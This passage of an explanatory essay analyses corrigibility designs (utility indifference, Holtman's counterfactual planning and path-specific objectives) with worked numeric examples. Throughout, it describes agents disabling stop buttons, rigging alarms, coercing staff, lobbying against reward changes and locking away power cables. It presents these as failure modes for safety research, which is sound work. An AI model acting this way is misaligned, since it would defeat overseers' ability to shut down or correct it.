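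The probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation. In the example, working is worth 40 points, disabling the button 30, and investing 45, the same values as for the agent that believes its button is dead. Like that agent, this one leaves the button alone and invests.

The shutdown utility, U_S, still determines what the agent does after the shutdown button is pressed. Later actions can't change B(a) by then, so the agent picks whatever scores highest on U_S.

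Carey examined a naive version of this calculation, in which an agent that stops at the button receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on from there. The agent is then indifferent between stopping and carrying on at that point, but it may still gain by never getting there. If carrying on from the button is worth 10 points and a detour around it leads to 40, compensation of 10 points won't prevent the detour. Carey suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

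Arbital describes another version, in which the offset is the best attainable normal utility minus the best attainable shutdown utility. It reports that an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors, is now thought to show a flaw in this version, and it warns generally to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The derivation above shows that the subtraction is harmless when the amount subtracted equals the shutdown utility the agent will go on to receive on average. Otherwise the agent can gain from the difference.

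### Learning of no press and forcing no press

The conditional expectation E[U_N | a, no press] is what the agent would expect after learning that nobody pressed the button, which can also be evidence about other things. Suppose the overseers press the button whenever they see a battery leaking. An agent that conditions on no press concludes that the battery is sound, so it does not prepare for leaks. An agent that uses the intervention do(Press = no) instead plans for a world in which the battery may well leak and nobody stops the work.

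Conditioning has a worse flaw, because the agent's own actions can change what the absence of a press is evidence for. Suppose the agent in the example has a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of adding 100 points to its total if it is still running. Given no press, investing is now worth 45 + 10, or 55. But suppose the agent can instead spend step 1 wiring an alarm that will bring the overseers to the button unless the ticket wins. Then the button goes unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the conditional value of wiring the alarm is 30 + 100, or 130. The agent wires the alarm, and nine times in ten the overseers stop the agent. Under do(Press = no), the ticket keeps its ordinary odds, so wiring the alarm is worth 30 + 10, or 40, and the agent invests.

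*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a trick of this kind, in which overseers will choose one of two goals for an AI. The first goal scores 1 if the AI's lottery ticket wins and the overseers have chosen that goal, and 0 if the ticket loses. The AI raises this goal's expected score, given that the overseers chose it, from 0.1 to 1 by arranging for them to choose it exactly when the ticket wins. A reader replied that a causal version of indifference does not have this problem, and Armstrong removed a remark from the post that said otherwise.

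Armstrong's earlier paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), suggests another way around this problem. In its setup, the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random device on the wire either passes the signal or blocks it. The designer makes the agent indifferent to what the device does and sets the chance of blocking so low that a press almost always works. If nothing the agent can influence affects the device, the agent learns nothing about lottery tickets or batteries from a blocked signal, so conditioning on a block gives the same result as forcing one.

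Armstrong notes that the direction of the adjustment matters. If the designer assigns the utility of worlds where the device blocks the signal to the matching worlds where the signal passes, the agent plans as if shutdown never worked. If the designer instead assigns the utility of worlds where the signal passes to the matching worlds where the device blocks it, the agent plans as if shutdown always worked. In the example, this second agent's figures match the factual planner's, and it disables the button even though it is indifferent to the device on the wire.

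The device causes a problem even when it is used in the right direction. The agent plans for a world in which people press the button and nothing happens. Armstrong later listed this among the problems with indifference, because people in that world would press the button again and panic that something so improbable had happened.

Conditioning also fails when the agent is certain that the signal will get through, because the average over blocked worlds becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong's first note on the idea, *Utility indifference* (2010), therefore recommends something like a quantum measurement, whose result the agent cannot predict. The guarantee that Carey and Everitt prove for utility indifference also assumes that the agent gives some chance to every instruction its overseers might send. An intervention needs no such assumption, because do(Press = no) is well defined even when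 a press is certain.

### The charge that it amounts to probability zero

Yudkowsky has complained that proposals for utility indifference keep running into one of two problems. Some are equivalent to giving a button press probability zero, so the agent tends to redesign itself without the button, which it treats as useless. Others make the agent behave as if a press had some fixed probability, such as 10%. As in the lottery trick, that agent has a reason to ensure a press if the universe does not allow perpetual motion, because it can then count on perpetual motion with a probability of nearly 90%.

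Koen Holtman, who developed counterfactual planning, agrees that his design chooses actions using an incorrect model, one that leaves out the stopping mechanism inside the agent's own computer. He also agrees that, as a side effect, the agent is indifferent to what happens to the stop button, which he thinks needs further measures. But he considers this incoherence narrow and deliberate, and far less dangerous than that of an agent that gets its arithmetic wrong. He points out that coherence depends on the goal used to judge it. An agent that looks irrational by its normal goal can consistently maximise a stranger one, and adding balancing terms makes such a goal explicit.

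Yudkowsky's equivalence holds for the balancing term, as the derivation shows. An agent that ranks options by E[U_N | a, no press] ranks them just as it would if it believed the button would not be pressed. An as-if design therefore makes the same bad investments as an agent with that belief and also neglects loose wires in the button. Armstrong accepts that indifference "must be combined with more active measures". But the equivalence covers only the ranking of options, and overseers depend on other things too.

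### Where the two agents part

One agent might have a one-in-a-million prior that its button works, whereas an as-if agent knows that the overseers will press a working button half the time.

| Situation | False-belief agent | As-if agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether it will get to finish | Predicts that it will | Gives an even chance |
| Three strong pieces of evidence that the button works | Switches to disabling it | Still invests |
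| The overseers press | Meets something it thought next to impossible | Meets something it expected, and turns to its shutdown utility |
| An offer of 1 point now for a loss of 100 if pressed | Accepts and sees no risk | Accepts and predicts an average loss of 49 |

The most important difference is how the two agents respond to evidence. Evidence that the button works weakens a false belief that it doesn't, but an as-if agent can safely accept that evidence because the probability of a press does not appear in the quantity it maximises. A simulation can test for this difference by giving the agent increasingly strong evidence that its button works and checking whether its choices change. The evidence has to be strong because a false belief can weaken considerably before any choice changes.

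Bets are less useful as a test. A bet normally reveals what someone thinks because winnings are worth the same to them whatever the outcome. The balancing term removes this condition by cancelling gains and losses that arrive only after a press. If a ticket costs 1 point and pays 3 if the overseers press, the as-if agent will refuse it, even though it knows that buying the ticket would gain half a point on average, so it will look as if it doesn't believe the overseers will press. To learn the agent's real estimate, the overseers would have to settle the bet outside the altered calculation, for instance by training a separate prediction module and scoring it only on accuracy.

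The last row of the table shows that this is also a practical weakness. Anyone who knows how the agent chooses can get large promises from it in return for very little, as long as the promises fall due only when someone presses the button. Armstrong acknowledges that, more generally, his agent will give up anything it may value after a change of goal for a tiny gain now. He calls this a requirement of indifference but concedes that it may still be undesirable. Knowing the true odds doesn't protect the agent, but it lets overseers foresee the loss if they can read the agent's predictions.

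An agent that has an accurate model but acts as if nobody will press the button may not answer questions honestly, because answering is also an action. If the agent chooses its words by the altered calculation, it will say whatever leads to the best results in a world where nobody presses the button, whether or not it is true. The accurate model makes honest answers possible, but a designer who wants them has to read them directly from the model or reward them separately.

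### A lie or part of the objective

A capable agent will notice if a designer has built a causal fiction into the way it chooses, but people disagree about what happens then.

On one view, the fiction is simply an error. Yudkowsky compares such schemes to building an AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He says this may work while the AI is dim, but strongly suspects that a much more intelligent version would start acting as if the answer were 4. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* raises a similar concern about altering an AI's probabilities. The AI might work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why. Since it would still prefer one outcome to the other, it might act to change the prior back.

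That last step depends on a preference that the as-if agent lacks. The false-belief agent wants to keep running and thinks that nothing threatens this, so learning the truth gives it a reason to act. An agent with a balancing term already knows the truth and has no preference about whether it keeps running. On this second view, the fiction specifies which results count, much as a person may want a promotion but not through a bribe. Armstrong likewise describes indifference as a change to the AI's values, and says the altered AI receives no wrong information but behaves "as if" a shutdown were impossible.

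The second view is harder to hold when the fiction is in the world model the agent plans with. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule under which an agent ignores any influence its choice has on other agents' decisions. The post presents it as an advantage that the agent ignores this influence only when it makes a decision, so it can keep an accurate model and go on updating it. In the comments, Holtman calls the planning model an intentional mis-approximation and classes the agent as a kind of counterfactual planner.

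Another commenter objects that the fiction is inconsistent. An agent that considers burning someone's kite must assume that this has no influence on what the person decides, so it could be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. Holtman replies that a causal model always computes some answer, and here it would predict a person miming with an invisible kite. He says the real danger is that a strange model may lead to bad decisions. He considers a model in which the agent's computer merely runs different software more plausible than one with invisible kites.

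The objection shows that a fiction used as an objective may not be a sensible one, so a designer has to check what the agent would do in the fictional world. It doesn't show that the agent will discover a lie, since the agent's accurate model contains the burnt kite. Part of Yudkowsky's worry also still applies. He is talking about AI systems that people train, and training might produce an actual false belief, or a shallow habit, where the designer meant to produce an objective. Whether an agent would keep even a genuine as-if objective when it could rewrite itself is a separate question.

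### Belief and acceptance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen draws a distinction that makes the second view more precise. He treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels it to be true. People can choose what to accept but not what to believe. A juror told to disregard a confession may be unable to stop believing it, yet can reach a verdict without relying on it.

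Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), stresses that acceptance can vary with the situation while belief does not. In one of his examples, a person planning building work takes it for granted, to be careful, that every cost will be at the top of its estimated range. If offered a bet on the final bill, the same person would reason from what they actually expect.

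In these terms, the as-if agent believes that the overseers are as likely as not to press the button, but when it ranks its actions, it accepts that they won't. The false-belief agent believes that it is safe from the button. The terms don't fit perfectly, because the designer, rather than the agent, adopts the policy, and we needn't assume that the agent feels anything.

The distinction also helps in choosing between conditioning and intervening. Cohen holds that someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to whatever follows from them. An agent that conditions on nobody pressing the button also accepts everything this implies, including that the batteries are sound and the tickets are winners. An agent that intervenes accepts only that nobody presses the button and what results from that, and it keeps its ordinary beliefs about the causes.

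Bratman's builder can tell planning from betting. A designer has to draw that line for the agent, and some activities, such as looking for evidence, are hard to place. The as-if agent in the example will invest no matter what it learns about its off button, so its own ranking gives that information no value. It will not give up even one point to check whether the button works, and knows only what it happens to learn about the button without giving up points.

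## Building a planner that plans in a counterfactual world

Counterfactual planning leads to the same choices as a balancing term, but instead of compensating the agent for a button press, the designer leaves the button's effect out of the model in which the agent plans. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) turns this idea into a procedure based on two diagrams. He uses it to design one agent with a stop button and another whose goal people can replace while it runs.

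His first illustration is a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. One diagram describes this game. A second describes the same game with a six on every side of the red die, which raises the average score from 7 to 9.5. Both diagrams are exact, and drawing the second does not change the real dice.

### Two diagrams and a predictor

The first diagram shows the learning world, where the agent acts and learns. At each step t, the environment is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A function S then gives the probability of every possible next state. Each step adds one entry to a record of observations, containing the old state, the action and the new state. A learning system uses this record to produce a predictor, L, which should approximate S.

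Holtman judges L only by how closely it approximates S, which he writes as L ≈ S. The designer decides how close is close enough, for example by setting a minimum score on a test that compares the two. This test doesn't use the agent's reward, so nothing in the design biases L towards a mistake about the button.

The second diagram shows the planning world. It starts from the current state, uses L in place of S, treats the actions as decisions, and adds a reward R_t at each step. The best policy is the one that maximises

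U_p = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …]

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. The agent builds a new planning world at every step and performs the action that the best policy recommends for the current state.

An agent is a factual planner if its planning world copies the learning world as faithfully as L allows, and a counterfactual planner if the designer makes the two differ on purpose. The simplest way to make them differ is to end the planning world after a few steps, even though the real agent keeps running. In the four-step example, an agent that counts only the current step and the next one values working at 15 points, disabling the button at 10 and investing at 7.5, so it chooses to work, as its overseers would want. If it counts three steps, working and disabling the button tie at 20 points, and if it counts all four, it disables the button.

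Holtman lists other advantages of a short horizon. The agent never starts projects that pay off late, so overseers can interpret its actions more easily, and mistakes in its reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. But many useful jobs take longer than that, so a designer will often prefer to keep the long horizon and remove one particular influence. The full procedure is:

1. Draw the learning world, including the record of observations.
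2. Train the predictor L until it is close enough to S.
3. Copy the environment into a planning world, and add the decisions and rewards.
4. Choose the variable the agent should ignore, and find every path that leads from a decision through that variable to a reward.
5. Delete or reroute arrows until no such path remains.
6. At each step, find the best action in the planning world and perform it in the real one.

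Once the fifth step has removed every path, U_p stays the same no matter which rule sets the variable's value, so the planning-world agent is indifferent to the variable. In the four-step example, the designer deletes the arrow from Press to Score but keeps the arrows from Judgement and Action to Press.

A designer can always get indifference this way by deleting the rewards themselves, but the resulting agent would be indifferent to everything and would do nothing useful. The hard part is choosing a cut that leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour as useful as possible.

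### The stop-button agent

For the stop-button agent, the learning world needs one extra variable, a mode that is either "go" or "stop". At every step, hand-written code checks three conditions, which Holtman calls safety interlocks, and sets the mode to "stop" for good if any of them holds:

- Someone has pressed the stop button.
- The agent has run for longer than a set time, T_max.
- The projected utility, U_p, is above a ceiling, U_max.

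In "stop" mode the agent does nothing, although a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown routine. The planning world has no mode. It is the same diagram a factual planner without interlocks would use, and it is counterfactual only because this agent has interlocks.

The planning world contains a stop button, and L predicts as well as it can when people will press it, but a press has no effect on what the agent can do next. This planning world therefore changes the effect of a press but not its probability, whereas one built with do(Press = no) contains no presses.

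| Model used for planning | How often people press | Effect on the agent | Work | Disable | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner | Half the time | Stops it | 25 | 30 | 22.5 |
| do(Press = no) | Never | None | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Stop-button agent | Half the time | None | 40 | 30 | 45 |

The stop-button agent, like the agent with a balancing term, leaves its button alone and over-invests, because it plans in a world where the earnings of steps 2 to 4 count in full. Better predictions don't help, because that world leaves out the only fact that would make investing look bad.

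The difference between "nobody presses" and "a press has no effect" matters when the button does more than change the mode. Suppose a press also cuts the power to the conveyor belts, so that the agent would earn nothing afterwards even if it kept sending commands. L learns about the belts as part of the environment. A path from Press to Score then runs through the power supply, and the values return to 25, 30 and 22.5, so the agent disables the button. To prevent this, a designer has to connect the button only to the mode, or cut the second path as well.

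The time limit is there in case the overseers can no longer reach the button. The ceiling protects against the agent's abilities growing too suddenly for them to react. Holtman follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1938 measured power by the ability to achieve goals, whether it comes from intelligence, wealth or anything else. U_p measures that ability. If the warehouse agent's best plan is usually worth 45 points and it one day finds a plan worth 5,000, such as taking over every other warehouse in the city, a ceiling of 100 stops it before it starts. The ceiling is missing from the planning world too, so the agent gains nothing by keeping its projected score below 100.

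However, the ceiling is imprecise, since an unusually large order might trigger it while a harmful plan with a modest payoff would not. It also depends on L, because U_p rises only if L predicts that the plan will succeed. Designers would also have to set the ceiling using the planning world's inflated figures, which in the example put the value of investing at twice what the agent will really earn.

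### Replacing the reward function

People are unlikely to write a good reward function on the first attempt. Holtman imagines owners who want an agent to make people happy and tell it to maximise the number of smiling humans. When the agent discovers drugs that cause smiling, the owners need to change the function to count only people who have not taken them. He therefore gives the agent an input terminal where people can enter a new reward function. The terminal continuously sends the current function to the agent's computer.

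In the learning world, the state has two parts. I_t is the signal from the terminal, and X_t is everything else, including the physical terminal. In the factual version of the planning world, the reward at each step comes from the reward function the terminal is sending at that step.

Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 clips or go to the terminal and enter a function that always returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

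| Action | Reward now | Next reward, factual version | Next reward, rerouted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Enter the huge reward | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | At most 10 |

The factual version enters the huge reward. It would also fight anyone who tried to stop it, because even a 1% chance of winning is worth about 10⁹⁹⁹⁸ points. A penalty for hurting people wouldn't help unless it was also astronomically large, and even then the agent could enter a function that omits it.

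In the safer version, Holtman reroutes the arrows to the rewards so that every future reward comes from I_0, the function the terminal is sending now. Deleting those arrows instead would leave the agent with no goal. He also deletes the arrows from the terminal's signal to the agent's decisions. In this version, entering the huge reward loses the agent 10 clips and doesn't change the next reward, so the agent makes clips. When people enter a new function in the real terminal, the agent's next planning world starts with that function, and the agent begins to pursue the new goal. Because it never planned for the change, it has no reason to oppose it.

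*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method, which it calls an elegant solution to the problem of agents that influence their own reward functions. The agent simulates the states that different policies would lead to and scores them all by its current or initial reward function. The paper draws the whole agent in one diagram. Holtman had tried to do the same for one of his earlier agents, which used a balancing term, but the graph's structure did not show where the indifference came from. Using two diagrams makes the safety measure visible as a missing arrow.

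Holtman applies his simulations of the earlier agent to the one with the rerouted arrows too, because both make exactly the same choices. The simulated agent runs a car factory. Its first reward function gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After the agent's sixth action, people replace this function with one that takes away 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can give up one petrol car in ten to lobby people to delay the change. A factual planner lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never comes. The earlier agent doesn't lobby at any of the eight lobbying strengths tested, and it switches to electric cars as soon as the function changes.

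The over-investment is clearest in one run of the same simulations, where the agent interrupts production just before the change to build extra petrol-car machinery that it never uses. Holtman compares this to a government office that keeps approving grants under an old policy until the day the new one takes effect, although everyone there knows it is coming. This is wasteful, but it also means that nobody in the office spends public money on trying to keep the old policy in place.

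The agent also neglects things it will need later. In another run, its electric-car machinery breaks at step 10 unless the agent maintains it at step 3. The agent skips the maintenance, switches to electric cars when people ask it to, and soon can't build any. A 10,000-point penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars makes it do the maintenance. People can adjust the penalty through the terminal because it is part of the reward function, but they have to foresee which abilities they will want the agent to keep.

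### Ways back to the button

The missing arrow removes what Holtman calls the direct incentive to control the button, which comes from the button's effect on the agent itself. Indirect incentives can remain because the planning world still contains a button and people who care about it, so a designer has to check what the agent could gain in that world.

His main example is coercion. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening to kill people unless they help make paperclips. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the people there behave like real people and expect it to work. They would find the threat more convincing if they couldn't reach the button, so the agent still has a reason to block their access to it.

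In the warehouse example, suppose a threat takes up step 1. If the staff give in, the agent earns 30 points in each later step, and if they don't, it earns the usual 10. While the staff can reach the button, they give in one time in ten, so the threat is worth 36 points, less than the 45 from investing. If the agent can also block the button during step 1, and the staff then give in half the time, the combined plan is worth 60 points and the agent carries it out. A utility ceiling of 50 would keep the agent from starting this plan, but a ceiling of 70 would not.

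Holtman also relies on the overseers reaching the button before the agent can block it. If L predicts that they always will, the agent gains nothing by trying to block it. The agent may still make the threat, since pressing the button does nothing in the planning world, but the real button works and the real staff can use it.

The agent may also have an incentive to take the equipment apart for its materials. Rerouting the arrows makes the agent indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the terminal is part of X_t, which still affects the reward. It contains metal that could become paperclips and parts that could repair a broken sensor. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying spare parts and scrap metal nearby, so that taking the terminal apart is never the most efficient way to get either. The designer has to do this in the real world, because L builds the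 planning world from observations of the real one.

That remedy makes the terminal an unattractive source of material but gives the agent no reason to protect it. If a delivery of scrap fails to arrive, the terminal may become the easiest source again.

### The people in the planning world

When people in the planning world press a button or enter a new reward function, nothing happens. Holtman points out that even an agent with human-level abilities may model people well enough to predict how they would react. In his simulations, they end up physically attacking the agent.

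In a second version of the car factory, if the agent keeps building petrol cars for three steps after people have changed its reward function, they conclude that something has broken and attack the machinery for petrol cars, wrecking it. This would never happen in reality, where the agent obeys the new function at once. But the agent in the planning world ignores the new function, so the planning agent expects a change of function to lead to an attack, which it can avoid by delaying the change. At medium strengths of lobbying, where each act delays the update by 0.4 to 0.8 steps, the real agent lobbied against the update, which the missing arrow was supposed to prevent.

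At strengths of 1 and above, the lobbying stopped. An agent with that much influence expects that it can hold off the attack after the change, so it loses nothing by letting the change happen. Holtman found it encouraging that the safety measure worked better for the more powerful agent. But the result comes from one small simulation, and the agent behaves well there only because it expects that it can manipulate people later.

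The stop-button agent has the same weakness. Suppose people who press the button and see no effect then pull out the power cable with probability r. Pulling the cable does end the agent's work in the planning world, because the cable is an ordinary part of the environment. Working is now worth 40 − 15r and investing 45 − 22.5r. If the agent can spend step 1 locking the cable away, doing so is worth 30, which is more than either option when r is above 2/3. In practice r is probably high, since people who urgently want a robot to stop will not give up after one button fails. The real agent then leaves its button alone but locks away the cable, which is the overseers' backup if the button ever breaks.

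A planning world built with do(Press = no) avoids this reaction, because nobody there presses a button and sees it fail. Holtman considers a further edit to the planning world, for a system whose model is a readable list of physical objects with their positions and movements. The designer could give the people in this model powerful weapons or allies they don't really have, so that the agent expects to lose a fight and doesn't start one. But Holtman warns that this could make the input-terminal agent more dangerous. Stronger people would do more damage in the imagined attack, which could give the agent more reason to prevent the update that provokes it.

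For that agent, Holtman prefers the opposite edit: removing some of the people's real weapons from the planning world, so that the agent makes no plans against them. In the warehouse, the designer would delete the effect of pulling the power cable from the model. The designer would have to do the same for every other way people might stop the robot, and would need a model in which they can find each one. Holtman describes the stop button on an input terminal as an invisible weapon of this kind that needs no such list, because the designer keeps its effect out of the planning world from the start.

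### Predicting situations that never occur

The planning world also depends on predictions about situations that are missing from the real record. The agent does nothing after someone presses the real button, so the record contains only an idle robot after each press. Yet the planning world has to show what would happen if the robot kept working. A predictor could fit the whole record and still predict that the agent's commands have no effect after a press, which would put the effect of the press back into the planning world. If L gives that prediction a probability above 2/3, the agent disables the button, even though the designer drew every arrow correctly.

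Holtman describes two predictors that would match the record perfectly but ignore the action the planner is considering. One is a giant table that lists which state followed which. The other contains a simulated copy of the agent's computer and moves the robot according to the copy's output. Both fail his test, which requires L ≈ S to hold for every combination of state and action, including those that have never occurred. No learning system can meet that standard from the record alone, but he expects that a preference for simple explanations, together with a large record that includes some random actions, will usually be enough.

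Random actions don't fill the gap for the stop button, because the agent takes none in "stop" mode. A designer could fill it with test runs in which someone presses the button while the mode stays at "go". Random actions are also risky, since one might damage an interlock. Holtman concedes that no known technique provably reduces the risks from faulty learning and random actions to zero, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms so that they are unlikely to fail together.

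The same problem arises in a simpler form with oracles, which are systems that answer questions about the future. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it a reason to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a trusted oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the prediction bankrupts the company, and the oracle receives the maximum reward. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it can't improve its score by influencing its readers.

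Holtman builds such a planner by defining a planning world in which the screen is always blank. People in that world never see the oracle's answer, which affects only the accuracy score. In the real world, the screen always shows an answer, so the record contains no blank screens from which L could learn how people behave without an answer.

An earlier design, from Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), gets the missing data by making the counterfactual happen. A subsystem occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle's reward depends on how accurate the erased answer was. The quality of the answers people read is therefore limited by how well the erased answers are scored. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure so that the erased answer can be scored.

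Holtman's version doesn't need real erasures if L learns from similar cases. People who have read an answer to an unrelated question know as little about the present question as if the screen had been blank, so L can use their behaviour. Whether this works depends on how similar the cases are, and a designer can check that only by sometimes blanking the screen.

Neither version controls what people do when they get no answer. If they routinely ask a second oracle the same question, the first will predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* therefore tells users not to ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. As with the power cable, people in the counterfactual world have found a substitute for the influence the designer removed.

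According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), accuracy about the next step is not enough for this kind of prediction. A model may produce plausible futures for two actions but change some hidden background fact between them, in which case the difference between the futures is poor evidence of what the actions do. Suppose the warehouse agent's model assumes a busy day whenever it predicts the results of investing and a quiet day whenever it predicts the results of working. It will attribute to investing orders that would have come in anyway. A designer testing L should therefore check that it holds such facts fixed across all the actions it compares, and also compare its forecasts with what happened.

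### Whether a rational agent must remove its interlocks

A common objection to every such design is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually remove the interlocks, because they get in the way of maximising R. Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. The agent that maximises R is in the planning world, where there are no interlocks to remove. The real-world agent, which does have interlocks, doesn't maximise R but performs whatever action the planning-world agent would choose.

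Holtman offers a reward function for anyone who insists that the real agent must be maximising something. The function gives the agent 1 point whenever the agent takes the action its design prescribes and 0 otherwise. The stop-button agent maximises this reward, so by that standard it is perfectly rational.

This answers the claim that intelligence alone forces an agent to remove its interlocks. That claim assumes that an agent that learns more will also get better at maximising R in the real world, but Holtman's design separates the two. As L improves, the stop-button agent predicts presses more accurately and still over-invests. The special reward function is no evidence that the agent is safe, however, because one could write a similar function under which an agent that attacks its overseers is also rational.

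Any argument that the agent is safe must rest on its incentives in the planning world, where the ordinary theory of incentives still applies. Thorstad restates Thornley's theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown. If such an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, and it prefers what it expects without a press of the stop button to what it expects after one, it will reliably prevent the press. In the basic stop-button design, the planning-world agent expects the same number of points either way, so the theorem does not imply that it will interfere. But if people respond to a failed button by pulling out the power cable, the planning-world agent again loses points after a press, and it has a reason to stop people from wanting to press the button at all.

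## Building an objective that counts only permitted causal paths

Holtman's stop-button agent starts too many long projects because its planning world leaves out the effect of pressing the button. A path-specific objective keeps the press and its effect in the calculation, and removes only the agent's influence over whether the press happens. The agent expects the overseers to stop it about half the time and expects to lose points when they do, but changing those odds would not raise its score.

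Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general procedure:

1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part and the rest.
2. Choose a default action.
3. Estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent took the default action.
4. Score each available action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part followed that course regardless.

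The agent then performs the highest-scoring action in the real world, where the delicate part may develop quite differently.

### Which parts of the world are delicate

A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers of a news feed cannot write down which beliefs its users ought to hold, and a feed that gets more reward by shifting those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

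Farquhar and colleagues list reasons why a reward for a delicate state may be hard to write or enforce. There may be no ethical ranking of the state's possible values, or the designers may have a ranking in mind but be unable to describe it. The law may forbid the obvious reward, as when the delicate state is the market price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences. Even a reward that is easy to write may be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the hardware that computes the reward, an agent that has altered the hardware may no longer face a penalty for doing so. An off switch is another example, because penalties can't cover every way of disabling it.

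Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to control it. If a news feed earns a point per click, its reward has no term for the user's political beliefs, but those beliefs affect clicks. By the path rule, the path from the choice of post through the user's beliefs to the clicks is enough for a control incentive.

### The formula and the proof

Let Z stand for the delicate state at all later steps and S for the rest of the state. At each step, Z, S and the agent's action can all influence the next values of both Z and S, and the reward may depend on any of them. The score for an action a is

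U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

where ā is the default action, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and ε stands for all the chance factors. In words, it is the total reward that would follow if the agent took action a and then kept to π, while the delicate state took the values it would have had, with the same luck, if the agent had taken ā. The agent picks the action with the highest average score over the possible values of ε.

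The formula comes from Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, which also subtracts the reward under the default action. That reward is the same for every option, so leaving it out does not change their ranking.

The proof that no control incentive remains has two parts. In the first, we delete every arrow in the task diagram that runs into a later delicate state from an action or from the rest of the state. Each later delicate state then depends only on earlier delicate states and on chance. No path leads from the agent's action to Z, so no path leads from the action through Z to the reward, and the path rule excludes a control incentive on Z.

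The second part shows that the agent has the incentives of this altered diagram. Wherever the original model used the actual value of Z, the altered model uses the value Z would have had under ā, so the total reward in the altered model is the path-specific score in the formula. An agent that maximises this score in the original model therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises total reward in the altered model.

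In the four-step shutdown example, the delicate state is whether the overseers press a working button, and Work is a sensible default action. Under Work, they press it with probability 1/2. The path-specific agent uses that probability for all three options, including Disable.

| Agent | Work | Disable | Invest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner | 25 | 30 | 22.5 | Disable |
| Holtman's stop-button agent | 40 | 30 | 45 | Invest |
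| Path-specific agent with Work as default | 25 | 15 | 22.5 | Work |

This agent values Disable 15 points lower than the factual planner does, because it doesn't count the 15 points it would gain by controlling the button. Its values for working and investing are the true ones, because neither action changes the chance of a press. So the agent leaves the button alone and also allows for the real chance of being stopped, which Holtman's agent cannot do. In this calculation a press also works, so nobody sees the button fail and reaches for the power cable, and the agent has no reason to lock the cable away.

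### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a small reward. A person is standing on the short path, but the agent can knock them into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
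| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person lands in the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, then takes the short path and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its options as though the person will stay put. Under that assumption, barging earns nothing because the short path stays blocked. Only the long path earns points, so the agent takes it and gets 1 point.

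To compare the agents, the researchers computed a second reward that subtracted 11 points for barging. Neither agent was trained on this reward.

| Agent | Points earned | Points after the penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a one-in-ten chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

A designer could have written the penalty into the reward here, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write it. The agent is then expected to score low on the ordinary reward, because it could earn part of that reward only by using the person as a means.

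The last row shows how the agent responds to changes that it did not plan. When a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent makes its next decision from the new situation, in which the short path is clear, and takes that path. The agent adapts to the delicate state but does not try to bring about a favourable one. The researchers say that in many cases this is what we want, and an agent that never took the short path would score lower even after the penalty. Still, the agent walks past someone it pushed into a river, because its score rewards neither pushing the person in nor helping them out.

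### Choosing the default and estimating its course

The method needs a forecast of the delicate state under the default action, and designers can get one in three ways. The most principled is to choose a default policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. This forecast accounts for the present situation and likely outside events, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.

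If they don't have one, they can write a rule for how the delicate state usually develops from its present value, which requires knowing only the normal trend. The easiest option is to freeze the delicate state at its present value, which works if they can record that value and expect it to change little.

In the shutdown example, the cruder methods can misstate how often overseers press the button. A designer's rule of thumb might put the figure at one time in four when it is really one in two. Freezing the button at its step 1 value is further off, because nobody has pressed it by then and this method assumes nobody ever will.

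| How the designer sets the course of the button | Chance of running | Work | Disable | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy of working | 1/2 | 25 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Rule of one press in four | 3/4 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 33.75 |
| Frozen at "not pressed" | 1 | 40 | 30 | 45 |

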